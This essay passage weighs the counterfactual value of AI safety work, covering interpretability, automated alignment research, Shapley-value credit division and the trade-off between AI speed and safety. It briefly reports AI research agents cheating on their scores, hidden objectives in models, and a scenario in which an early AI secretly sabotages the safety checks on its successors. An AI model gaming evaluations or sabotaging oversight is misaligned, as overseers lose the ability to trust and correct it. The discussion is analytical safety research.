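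Company teams also leave gaps. *Rohin Shah on AGI safety* quotes Shah as saying that his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead and isn't trying to forecast every problem that AI will raise. Someone outside a company can choose problems that its staff are unlikely to reach in time. The researcher Geoffrey Irving cofounded the nonprofit Resolution to pursue such neglected bets, according to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*. These bets may be less likely to work, but if one does, it is less likely that someone else would have done it anyway.

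Universities employ far more AI researchers than the dedicated safety field does, so even if only a small part of their work helps with safety, the total could be large. In an earlier online exchange about this argument, a critic replied that people working on other problems rarely help with the core of alignment. He guessed that the dedicated community had done about 70 percent of the useful work, weighted by value. The argument's proponent had counted researchers because that was easy, and agreed that weighting by value would be better.

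Governments do safety research too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines the dangers of leaving alignment research to AI. This is dedicated work, since nobody does it for profit. A private donor can expect it to continue, so it belongs in the donor's baseline. But an estimate of the value of dedicated work as a whole should include what this research contributes.

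It is less clear whether governments would have set up AI safety institutes without the safety community. In a 2026 forum debate, a sceptic argued that Australia's institute might have happened anyway, because the government's statements about it seemed to stress deepfake pornography and jobs more than existential risk. A defender credited the community with creating more government institutes and staffing them better. Christiano's time as head of AI safety at the US institute fits the claim about staffing.

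### Did the safety community speed up interpretability?

The same debate also covered interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The sceptic argued that companies would have wanted this research anyway, because customers don't like buying systems they can't see inside. He also thought the research was still far from explaining more than a few components of a model at a time.

Defenders answered that interpretability tools had already helped people find misalignment. They cited an experiment in which teams of auditors looked for a hidden objective in a model. The teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. The sceptic asked whether the successful teams had just searched the data for the answer. Another participant said the main disagreement was whether the safety community had made interpretability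 research start earlier or grow faster, since interpretability might work very well and still owe little to that community.

The best evidence that dedicated safety work made interpretability research grow faster was a comparison of AI companies. One defender of this view counted citations to each company's recent interpretability papers and compared the counts with an outside rating of its safety practices. Anthropic and Google DeepMind came out ahead of OpenAI, and all three were far ahead of everyone else. If customer demand were the main reason for this research, companies selling similar products should be doing similar amounts of it. But the count was crude, and companies with strong research departments might do well on both measures for other reasons.

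The evidence for an earlier start is mostly about individuals. Amodei credits Chris Olah, who later cofounded Anthropic with him, as one of the first people to attempt a systematic programme for understanding these models, though Amodei acknowledges that his account reflects what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Olah attended an effective altruism conference in 2015 where AI risk dominated the discussion, but that doesn't prove that concern about risk led him to the subject, or that nobody else would have taken it up.

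By August 2025, interpretability research had support well beyond the safety community. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes a meeting of academic and industry researchers that Anthropic organised with Goodfire, an interpretability company. Someone would very likely be doing this research by now even without the safety community. It is much more plausible that the community brought the research forward by a few years than that it would never have existed otherwise.

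Those few years could still be worth a lot. The early start adds little if latecomers would have caught up before dangerous AI arrived, but they might have run out of time if Christiano is right about how soon it could arrive.

### If AI does the research

AI systems could also replace today's safety researchers. antimonyanthony's essay *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* starts from a common argument against research on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. According to this argument, doing the research now makes little difference, because aligned AI can do it if alignment succeeds, and people will have little hope of shaping the future if alignment fails.

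The essay replies that the same reasoning lowers the value of alignment research. OpenAI's alignment team planned mainly to delegate alignment work to AI, and delegation was part of Anthropic's plan too. If AI can safely do the work later, people add less by doing it now, whatever the research topic. Suppose the work of dedicated human researchers is worth one percentage point, but AI would do four fifths of it in time if they didn't. The researchers then add only 0.2 percentage points.

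One reply under the essay accepts this discount for alignment. Another says that alignment work is probably still more likely than s-risk work to change the outcome, but that people overstate the difference. The two discounts can differ under this argument, which only rules out applying one to s-risk research and none to alignment.

AI agents can already do some kinds of safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten well-known problems to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), power seeking and hallucination. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, waited for another AI to approve the code, and trained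 the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests, and the agents shared their findings before trying again.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the AI agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten problems while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The methods also worked on a safety test that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, compared with 20 percent for human ideas.

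The human ideas came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. These ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

The contest was unequal because the researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better, with more time, resources and incentive.

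The experiment also didn't show what AI could do without dedicated safety researchers, because the agents built on their work. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods followed an approach that people published in 2023. Without the survey of earlier research, agents closed 20.7 percent of the gap instead of 29.4 percent, though that comparison rests on single runs. People also chose the problems and the tests.

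Several of the ten problems matter to customers, so companies would probably have worked on them anyway. If AI now solves them cheaply, it may mostly be replacing work already counted in the companies' two points. The one point credited to dedicated work is more likely to depend on problems without a good test. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research whose quality is hard to judge. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

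New or rare problems are harder still, because agents have no score to improve until somebody notices the problem and builds a test for it. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability. They also caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts and excluded those results. Most of these were simple reruns in the hope of a better score by chance, but an agent that tried hard to avoid detection could do more damage.

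In one early test, the agents came closer to replacing a company's own alignment work. A less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version then scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, while the released model, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. The audit covered only the same ten problems, and the unfinished version had already received some alignment training. Even so, the result suggests that AI can do a good part of the routine alignment work on a leading model.

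Bowkis and colleagues explain why people might still need to do important work before handing the rest to AI. Under a typical plan, each generation of AI helps to judge whether the next one is safe. If the first generation is secretly working against its developers, it can sabotage everything that follows. The plan can also fail without any sabotage. People train AI on their own judgements, so where those judgements are unreliable, AI learns to produce research that looks right to them. The remaining mistakes will tend to be those reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents with the same training may also make the same mistakes, so a hundred studies that agree could provide little more evidence than one.

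In most sciences, researchers eventually find and correct such errors. In alignment, a developer may release a dangerous system before they do. Irving, who worked with Bowkis on the paper, expects a turning point once models surpass human intelligence. Until then, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good. Afterwards, models will increasingly provide the feedback that trains their successors.

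Alignment research, unlike some other research, cannot wait until trustworthy AI exists. Suppose AI systems doing alignment research will add ten percentage points to the chance of success if their work is sound, and nothing if it contains a fatal mistake that nobody notices. Early human research that raises the chance of sound work from 60 to 65 percent then adds half a percentage point to the chance of success, even if AI does nearly everything else. It adds more if unsound work would have falsely reassured a company into releasing a system that it would otherwise have held back.

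AI can help with some of this early work. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using it for experiments that improve people's ability to evaluate AI, including methods of detecting hidden goals. But people need an independent way to check the results before they can rely on them. Bowkis and colleagues see two leading approaches. One is to train AI on tasks people can judge and predict how it will behave on tasks they can't judge. The other is to break hard judgements into parts people can check. Neither is ready. Christiano told Patel that no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AI will find the missing solution, which it would have to do while its own capabilities were growing very fast.

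## How should credit be divided when AI and safety are both needed?

Suppose an AI system discovers a cure, but would have caused a catastrophe instead if no one had made it safe. The people who built the system and the people who made it safe can each correctly say that there would have been no cure without them. But adding their claims together counts the cure twice.

In the running example, the world is worth 10 without AI, 90 with AI but no dedicated safety work, and 93 with both, so the two together add 83. Removing AI loses all 83, because safety work has no purpose without AI, and removing only safety work loses 3. These losses add up to 86, which is 3 more than the total gain, because the 3 that safety work adds is counted in both.

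The excess is much larger in the pessimistic version, where safety work raises the chance of success from 5 to 90 percent. The joint gain over a world without AI is 80. Removing AI loses 80, but removing safety work loses 85, because companies still build AI and the world is then worth 5. The two losses add up to 165, more than twice the joint gain.

Both losses are correct, because each describes a world where one group disappears and the other stays, but they aren't shares of the total. *The Shapley Value*, a set of game theory course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the extreme case of a group that produces 1 together and nothing if any member is missing. Each member's contribution is then 1, so the group can't give every member what they contributed.

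Counterfactual values can also add up to less than the total value created. Nuño Sempere points out in *Shapley values* (2019) that Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so neither made a difference to whether the world got it. The same is true of two AI companies if either would have built the same system without the other.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value is a way of dividing the total so that the shares always add up. Imagine the contributors joining one at a time, with each getting credit for what it adds to those already there. A contributor's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1953, and Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it central to the theory of cooperative games. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal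 worth to a coalition formed at random". The formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of contributor i, n is the number of contributors, S is a group that doesn't include i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the gain the group would achieve alone. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is what i adds by joining S. The sum covers every possible S, including the empty group. With two contributors there are only two orders, so each counts for half.

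Four properties single out this formula:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total gain.
- Symmetry: contributors who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Linearity: if the gain has two parts, such as better health and higher incomes, dividing each part separately and adding the shares gives the same result as dividing the whole.
- Null player: a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing.

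*Shapley value*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, lists only three axioms because its version of efficiency includes the null-player rule. Without that rule, an equal split would also satisfy the axioms, and safety work in the optimistic example could be credited with 41.5 for adding 3.

In that example, AI adds 80 if it joins first and 83 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 81.5. Safety work adds nothing if it joins first and 3 if it joins second, so its value is 1.5. In the pessimistic example, AI turns a world worth 10 into one worth 5 if it joins first, which adds −5. It adds 80 if it joins second, so its value is 37.5. Safety work adds nothing if it joins first and 85 if it joins second, so its value is 42.5.

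| Gain over a world without AI | Default chance of success 90% | Default chance of success 5% |
|---|---|---|
| AI without dedicated safety work | 80 | −5 |
| AI and safety work together | 83 | 80 |
| Lost if AI is removed | 83 | 80 |
| Lost if safety work is removed | 3 | 85 |
| The two losses added together | 86 | 165 |
| Shapley value of AI | 81.5 | 37.5 |
| Shapley value of safety work | 1.5 | 42.5 |

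Safety work is credited with half of its counterfactual value in both cases, but the results differ because AI alone is worth different amounts. In the optimistic case, AI is credited with the 80 it would have achieved alone plus half of the 3 that safety work adds. In the pessimistic case, AI alone does harm, so its credit is −5 plus half of the 85 that safety work adds. Safety work therefore gets more than half of the joint gain, because the harm AI would do alone is subtracted from AI's share.

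### Who counts as one contributor?

The shares also depend on how we group the contributors. Sempere illustrates this with invented figures for an Indian state of 10 million people. The government spends $60 million and vaccinates 30 percent of them. A charity spends $100,000 on reminders, which raises the rate to 35 percent, or 500,000 more people. The charity's Shapley value is half of that, 250,000 vaccinations, at 40 cents each. But if we treat the government as ten separate bodies, all of them necessary, the charity becomes one of eleven contributors. Its Shapley value then falls to about 45,000 vaccinations, at $2.20 each, even though the reminders have the same effect.

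The same thing happens if we divide up the AI industry. Take the pessimistic example, but suppose society won't build AI unless it is safe. The joint gain of 80 then depends on both AI and safety work, and each gets 40. If we list chip makers and AI laboratories separately, and neither can produce advanced AI without the other, there are three necessary contributors and each gets about 26.7. Safety's share falls from a half to a third. If we instead keep the industry whole and divide safety work into technical research and policy, both necessary, safety's combined share rises to two thirds.

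Safety work gets a larger share of the credit when the industry is divided into rivals instead of partners. Suppose two laboratories could each build advanced AI without the other. Safety work then gets 53.3 and each laboratory gets 13.3, because only safety work is indispensable. Sempere finds the same pattern in hiring. If three equally good applicants with nothing else to do compete for a job that produces 100, the organisation gets 75 and each applicant gets about 8.3.

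Sempere later acknowledged this weakness. Ideally, contributors couldn't gain or lose credit by merging or splitting up, but no rule can guarantee that while keeping all of the Shapley value's defining properties. Anyone using Shapley values therefore has to settle the list of contributors first, and people with a stake in the result will disagree about who belongs on it.

It is also unclear whether machines should count as contributors. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), an essay against dividing credit, compares paying a person to deliver a life-saving medicine with paying a robot to deliver it. A donor who shares credit only with people gets half the credit in the first case and all of it in the second, though the patient survives either way. AI agents already do some safety research, so anyone dividing the credit for that research has to decide whether to treat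 the agents as contributors or tools.

### Scissors, mortar and bricks

Some philosophers and scientists have doubted that credit for a joint product can be divided at all. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, Mill considered whether nature does more of the work in farming than in manufacturing, and thought the question was confused. He argued that when two things are equally necessary, it is meaningless to say how much of the result each produced. He compared it to asking which half of a pair of scissors does more of the cutting, or whether five or six contributes more to thirty.

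The biologist Richard Lewontin made a similar argument about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006). If two men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting how many each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we cannot tell who contributed more by comparing the amounts of mortar and brick. Lewontin concluded that when causes interact, we cannot say how much of a single result each one produced.

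How much Mill's objection matters depends on how much of the gain requires both AI and safety work. In the optimistic example, AI would add 80 without dedicated safety work, so the objection applies only to the last 3. In the pessimistic example, there is no gain unless both are present, so it applies to the whole 80. The Shapley value still produces a figure, but its rules require it to split the joint gain equally, and the equal split is not evidence that each side caused half.

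In Mill's example of five times six, nobody can say how much of the thirty comes from the five, but we can still calculate what a change to either number would add. Raising the five to six would add 6, and raising the six to seven would add 5. We can calculate the value of safety work in the same way, by multiplying the change it makes in the probability of success by the value of success.

Lewontin recommended studying what he called the norm of reaction, a table of the results that each combination of genes and environment would produce. The equivalent here is a table of what the world is worth with neither AI nor safety work, with each alone, and with both. The Shapley values are calculated from this table but contain less information. For example, AI would still get 37.5 and safety work 42.5 if AI alone did no harm and safety work were somehow worth 5 without any AI. But removing safety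 work would then lose 80 instead of 85.

### Choosing what to do next

A donor deciding on a grant needs to know what the grant would add. Dividing credit can mislead the donor, as Parfit (1984) showed with two rescue missions in *Reasons and Persons*. In both, a hundred people will die unless four rescuers save them together. In the first mission, four others are available without me, and I could save ten people elsewhere. If I join anyway, my equal share of the credit is twenty lives, which looks better than ten, but the ten people elsewhere die needlessly. In the second mission, nobody can replace me, and I could save fifty people elsewhere. My share for joining is twenty-five lives, which looks worse than fifty, but if I go elsewhere, the hundred people die.

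Parfit concluded that people should compare everything that would follow from each choice, and ignore whether others also helped. By this measure, each of the four rescuers in the second mission saves a hundred lives. He didn't think this was a problem, because none of them saves the hundred alone. A safety researcher is like the rescuer in the first mission if someone equally good would replace them, and like a rescuer in the second if their departure would end a valuable project.

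Sempere later argued that Shapley values can handle these cases if the calculation includes what I could do elsewhere. On his assumptions, my credit is 62.5 if I join the second mission and 50 if I leave it, so I should join. But my credit rises only because the number of people saved rises, so I could have compared how many people each choice would save.

Sempere's case is stronger when several people are choosing at once. In an example he takes from Rohin Shah, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. One project costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, and two others cost $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If Alice and Bob both fund the large project, each can claim all 15 units, which looks better than the 10 from a small project. But funding both small projects would do 20 units of good in total. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the large project and 10 each for the small ones, so following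 those values would lead them to fund the small ones.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that this fails once Bob has paid for the large project. Alice then chooses between adding 15 and adding 10, and a simple use of Shapley values would lead her to add 10. He thought Shapley values were better suited to decisions that everyone is still making together. Sempere replied that if Alice always treats Bob's commitment as fixed, Bob can commit early to his favourite project and force her to complete it. That is a good reason for Alice to consider how Bob will respond to her policy, but a careful counterfactual estimate should also include those responses, since they are consequences of her policy.

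Alice and Bob could also talk to each other. Parfit thought people should ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and persuade it to do so if they can.

Toby Crisford made a similar point in the discussion of David Manheim's essay *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*. People who share the same goals can agree on the best plan and act as one agent. A single agent's Shapley value equals its counterfactual value. In his example, put in terms of vaccines, three teams could each spend 2 on an independent attempt at a vaccine, with a 50 percent chance of success. Success is worth 8, and a second success adds nothing.

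| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success | Expected benefit | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The best plan is one or two attempts. But when all three teams are deciding, each has a positive Shapley value of a third. If each goes ahead for that reason, they make three attempts and gain only 1. Another participant replied that teams should compare their Shapley value with what else the money could do. That comparison helps if the money has a better use, but even a team with no other use for its money should keep it if two others are already trying.

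Manheim came to agree that Shapley values were the wrong tool for choosing what to fund, but he still thought that advice to improve counterfactual estimates left the problem of cooperation unsolved. Funders who mainly want to reduce the risk from AI should often be able to agree on a plan. Agreement is harder for companies and governments that want different things from AI.

### When benefits come in lumps

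It is difficult to estimate what the next grant would add when nothing happens until enough people have contributed. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, imagine two farmers who can move a heavy lump of magma together but not separately. The first to arrive adds nothing, and the second adds the whole result. If the owner of the field assumed the next worker would be as useless as the first, she would never hire anyone. Côté and Steuwer call this mistake "myopic marginalism", the assumption that the next dollar will achieve about as much as the last one did.

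The assumption works quite well for mosquito nets, since one more net does about as much good as the one before. It fails for customs that persist because everyone expects everyone else to follow them. Côté and Steuwer give the example of footbinding in China, which lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had stopped. Someone who measured the results of the campaign against footbinding just before the tipping point would have seen little reason to continue it.

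An agreement among AI companies could work the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that it would raise the chance of success by five percentage points once enough companies had signed, and that the number required is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20. The first signature then has a one in twenty chance of being decisive, so it is worth 0.25 points. If ten companies have signed without effect, the required number must be between 11 and 20. The next signature then has a one in ten chance of being decisive, so it is worth 0.5 points, twice as much as the first. But the lack of results could also be a sign that the agreement will never work, and a real estimate would have to allow for that.

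Parfit reasoned about voting in the same way. Even a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American presidential election can justify the trouble of voting, because the result affects so many people. Counterfactual reasoning can therefore account for benefits that arrive only once a threshold is reached, provided that the estimate includes the chance of reaching it.

Côté and Steuwer doubt that anyone can estimate that chance well. They accept that the Shapley value solves the problem in principle, but calculating it requires knowing what every possible group of contributors would achieve. The farmers know that moving the lump takes two people, while campaigners rarely know how many people they need to persuade. Past campaigns are an unreliable guide because there are few of them and circumstances differ. Côté and Steuwer conclude that donors can reasonably support either predictable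 programmes or ones with lumpy benefits, though they themselves would still favour organisations that meet their goals and whose goals plausibly lead to the desired result.

Evidence is even scarcer for AI safety, because superintelligence has not yet arrived. A donor can compare two grants for similar research with some confidence, but comparing research with a campaign for an international agreement depends mostly on guesses about thresholds.

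### Judging a record

Counterfactual values work less well for deciding who deserves praise or blame after the event. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, when the first release is enough to do all the damage. None of the ten gets any blame under counterfactual values, because the other nine would have caused the same damage anyway. Under the Shapley value, each gets a tenth of the blame.

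AI companies can use the same excuse when they say that a rival would build a dangerous system if they didn't. In the pessimistic example without safety work, AI makes the world worse by 5. If ten companies would each have built it without the others, each company's counterfactual harm is zero and its Shapley value is −0.5. Parfit rejected the excuse without dividing the harm. He argued that if two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him, both act wrongly because together they kill him, even though neither makes a difference alone.

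The same problem arises with successes. Manheim's essay discusses the three Covid vaccines from AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Moderna that Western regulators began approving in December 2020. In hindsight, each made little difference because the other two existed, but nobody knew beforehand which would succeed. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of working, each had a 12.5 percent chance of being the only success. Those chances add up to 37.5 percent, although the chance that at least one would work was 87.5 percent. Shapley values give each team a third of the 87.5 percent, or about 29 percent.

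Suppose three safety teams look for ways to detect hidden goals in AI models, and all succeed. If a team is rewarded only when, in hindsight, the others would have failed without it, none of them earns a reward, and teams will learn to avoid problems that others are working on. It is useful for teams to spread out to some extent, but a difficult problem may well deserve three attempts. A prize fund could divide the reward using Shapley values, based on each team's chances of success when it started, so that luck matters less.

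Shapley values still don't account for effort. Sempere later noted that two equally necessary contributors get equal credit even if one did nearly all the work. A reader of *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* argued that much of the dispute comes from confusing a rule for assigning credit with a rule for making decisions. That seems right, and it means a safety team can deserve a large reward for past work without being the best recipient of the next grant.

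### Adding up results across causes

Adding up the impact reports of several organisations can count the same result more than once. Sempere describes a case where saving a life takes a charity to do the work, an evaluator to recommend the charity, a philosopher to popularise giving, and a donor with $5,000. Each can correctly say that the life would have been lost without them. If each spent $5,000, each can also report saving a life for $5,000, but saving another life would cost $20,000 if all four had to repeat their part.

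Safety work often has several necessary contributors too. Suppose researchers invent a test for hidden goals, a company adopts it, and a regulator makes sure the company acts on the results. If the test raises the chance of success by one percentage point and all three were necessary, each could claim the full point, for a total of three. An analyst comparing safety with other causes should count one point and add up the costs of all three. Otherwise, a cause where each result requires a hundred organisations could look as cheap as one where each requires four. Shapley values would give each contributor a third of a point, which is useful only if the analyst needs separate figures for the organisations.

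For AI and safety work, a simpler way to avoid double counting is to credit AI only with what it would add without dedicated safety work, and safety work with the rest. In the optimistic example, AI gets 80 and safety work 3, for a total of 83. In the pessimistic example, AI gets −5 and safety work 85, for a total of 80. This fixes the order in which the two join, which the Shapley value is designed to avoid. But there is a good reason to put AI first here, because companies would build it without dedicated safety work, while safety work would have no purpose without AI. Safety work also gets its full counterfactual value, so the same figure can be used to judge whether the work as a whole is worth its cost.

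## What is faster AI worth, compared with safer AI?

In the optimistic example, AI adds 80 without any dedicated safety work. If a company speeds AI up, but its rivals would have built the same AI a year later, the company has added only the value of having AI a year earlier, minus any harm it did by hurrying, rather than the whole 80.

Getting a cure a year sooner can matter a great deal. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure just a few years later. Someone who had brought that cure forward by a few years might have saved his father, even though the world would have got the cure anyway.

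In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord argues that causing a permanent increase in the pace of progress provides only a one-off head start if the same increase would have happened later anyway. A head start seems far less valuable than an increase that would not otherwise have happened, because the lead from such an increase keeps growing. Ord thinks the agricultural revolution would probably have happened later anyway, since it began independently in at least five parts of the world. The same is probably true of advanced AI, since several companies are racing to build it.

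### Ten million years for one percentage point

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the value of speed and safety in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), long before that race began. He imagined people settling the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, with ten billion people around each of its ten trillion stars. On those figures, every second of delay in settling it means the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

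Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who counts possible future people should put safety first, even though that view might seem to favor advancing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, since one percent of a billion years is 10 million years.

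Christiano (2013), in *How useful is “Progress”?*, gave a related reason for caring less about speed, which is that faster progress gets humanity to its destination sooner but doesn't change the destination. He developed the argument in *On progress and prosperity* (2014). Christiano agreed that progress had made life much better, and expected faster AI progress to greatly benefit his own generation. But he argued that growth has limits, citing Robin Hanson's calculation that if growth continued at 1 percent of its current rate for 1 percent of the sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy would have to become about 10¹⁴⁰ times as valuable as modern society.

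Our distant descendants will therefore live in a world where progress has mostly ended, whether or not we speed it up. Christiano imagined replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People in the nineteenth century would have been much better off, but in the long run the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner.

A critic replied that some dangers, such as asteroids or a visit from aliens, would arrive at the same time however advanced we are, and that faster progress would leave us better prepared for them. Christiano put the chance of such events at less than 0.01 percent a year. He thought most of the serious dangers come from technology, so faster progress brings them closer almost as quickly as it improves our ability to cope. In his view, the speed of progress matters much less than whether people learn to solve problems faster than they create them.

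### The area between two curves

Ord's chapter gives a way to calculate what a head start is worth. It uses a curve of the value humanity produces each year, from now until humanity ends. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, and the value of any change is the area between the old curve and the new one. If all progress happens earlier, the curve shifts to the left.

If humanity will end on a fixed date, for example because the sun burns out, a one-year head start skips a year like this one and adds a year like the last one. Write v₀ for the value humanity produces per year now, v₁ for the value per year at the end, and t for the length of the head start in years. Then:

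Value of a head start, if the end date is fixed ≈ (v₁ − v₀) × t

If progress brings the end forward by the same amount, humanity still skips a year like this one but gets nothing in return:

Value of a head start, if the end also comes sooner ≈ −v₀ × t

Suppose humanity produces 1 unit of value a year now, 10 in its final year, and 8 on average over a million years. A one-year head start adds 9 units if the end date is fixed, but loses 1 if the end also comes a year earlier. Cutting the risk of immediate extinction by one percentage point adds 1 percent of 8 million, or 80,000. If the future lasted ten million years with the same average, the 80,000 would become 800,000, but the value of the head start wouldn't change.

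Ord compares the harmful case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he argues that we can't know whether a head start is good or bad without knowing what will eventually end humanity, which histories of progress rarely discuss.

AI fits the harmful case if AI itself is the most likely thing to end humanity, because speeding up AI then brings the danger forward too. The outcome could be even worse than Ord's formula suggests if safety research doesn't speed up to match, since humanity would have a year less to prepare. But Ord allows that getting AI sooner might let humanity avoid some of the dangers it would otherwise have faced in the meantime. If nuclear war and engineered pandemics carried a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year,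 and AI would end that risk, having AI a year sooner would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point.

### The case for people alive today

The argument for speed is much stronger if only people who already exist count, as Bostrom recognised in 2003. A utilitarian who cares only about those people would have to weigh the risk that they die in a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age before technology can save them.

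He returned to the problem in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. He also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 more years of life.

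If the alternative is never to build superintelligence, launching it now increases life expectancy as long as:

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

The break-even risk is therefore about 97 percent. Even a gamble that would almost certainly kill everyone would lengthen the average life, because the small chance of success would add so many years.

Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching, though, so Bostrom also models waiting. He assumes that people die at a constant rate of one in 40 per year until launch. If s is the share of today's population still alive at launch and p is the risk at that point, then:

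Expected years per person = 40 × (1 − s) + s × (1 − p) × 1,400

The paper uses this formula to find the best launch date. The formula can also separate the value of AI, safety and speed, which Bostrom doesn't do. The figures below are calculated from his assumptions and are not his results.

At a risk of 20 percent, launching now gives each person an expected 1,120 years of life, which is 1,080 more than never launching. Cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 1 percent of 1,400, or 14 years. If launch comes a year later and the risk stays the same, 2.5 percent of people die before it and lose the chance of a very long life. The average loss across the population is about 27 years.

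A company that brings superintelligence forward by a year can therefore claim credit for 27 years per person. Crediting it with all 1,080 years overstates its contribution fortyfold. A company that brings superintelligence forward by a month can claim only 2.2 years, and that gain is wiped out if hurrying raises the risk by as little as 0.16 percentage points.

A year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about two percentage points, from 20 percent to 18. The threshold is lower when the risk is higher, because delaying a launch loses less when the launch is more likely to fail. At a risk of 50 percent, a cut of 1.2 points is enough, and at 80 percent, 0.4 points is enough.

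In 2003 Bostrom estimated that reducing risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In his later model, the same reduction is worth a delay of about six months to people alive today. The first figure is roughly 20 million times the second, mainly because it includes everyone who might ever live.

### How much the assumptions matter

The constant death rate makes a short delay look much more harmful than it is. In the model, 2.5 percent of people die each year, which would be about 200 million deaths in a population of eight billion. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent. The model gets the average remaining lifespan of 40 years right, but most people die towards the end of that period rather than at an even rate from the start. With the actual number of deaths, a year's delay loses about 8 years of life per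 person instead of 27, and is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by little more than half a percentage point.

The table shows how the results change with this and two other assumptions, all at a risk of 20 percent. The last two rows keep the constant death rate.

| Assumption | Break-even risk of launching now or never | Years gained by launching now | Value of one point less risk | Cost of a year's delay | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
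|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic model | 97% | 1,080 | 14 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| Actual number of deaths per year | 97% | 1,080 | 14 | 8 | 0.6 points |
| Success gives 60 more years, not 1,400 | 33% | 8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 points |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 44% | 7.9 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 1.4 points |

Bostrom considers the 60-year case himself, as a world where superintelligence somehow fails to cure ageing. The case for haste is then very weak. Discounting matters almost as much for the break-even risk, because most of the 1,400 years lie so far ahead that a 3 percent discount makes them nearly worthless. (If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the break-even risk would go back up from 44 to 72 percent.)

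The average also hides a conflict between the interests of old and young people. If the risk is 20 percent, someone with 60 years left should accept a year's delay that cuts it by 1.3 percentage points, while someone with five years left should want a cut of almost 18. Bostrom therefore argues that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off, including the old and sick, should favour an earlier launch.

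How long to wait depends on how fast safety improves. In the basic model, with a starting risk of 20 percent, launching immediately is best if safety research removes only 5 percent of the remaining risk each year. If it removes 30 percent a year, the best delay is 3.2 years, by which time the risk is 6.4 percent. If it removes 90 percent a year, the best delay is 1.3 years. The best delay is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because very slow research achieves too little to justify waiting and very fast research soon removes most of the risk.

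Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first dangerous systems exist, when researchers can study those systems and use them to help with the research. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This depends on somebody being able to stop at the right moment. He acknowledges that a leading company has only a few months before its competitors catch up, and that a badly designed government pause could push development into military programmes or less careful countries.

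### Who is missing from the model?

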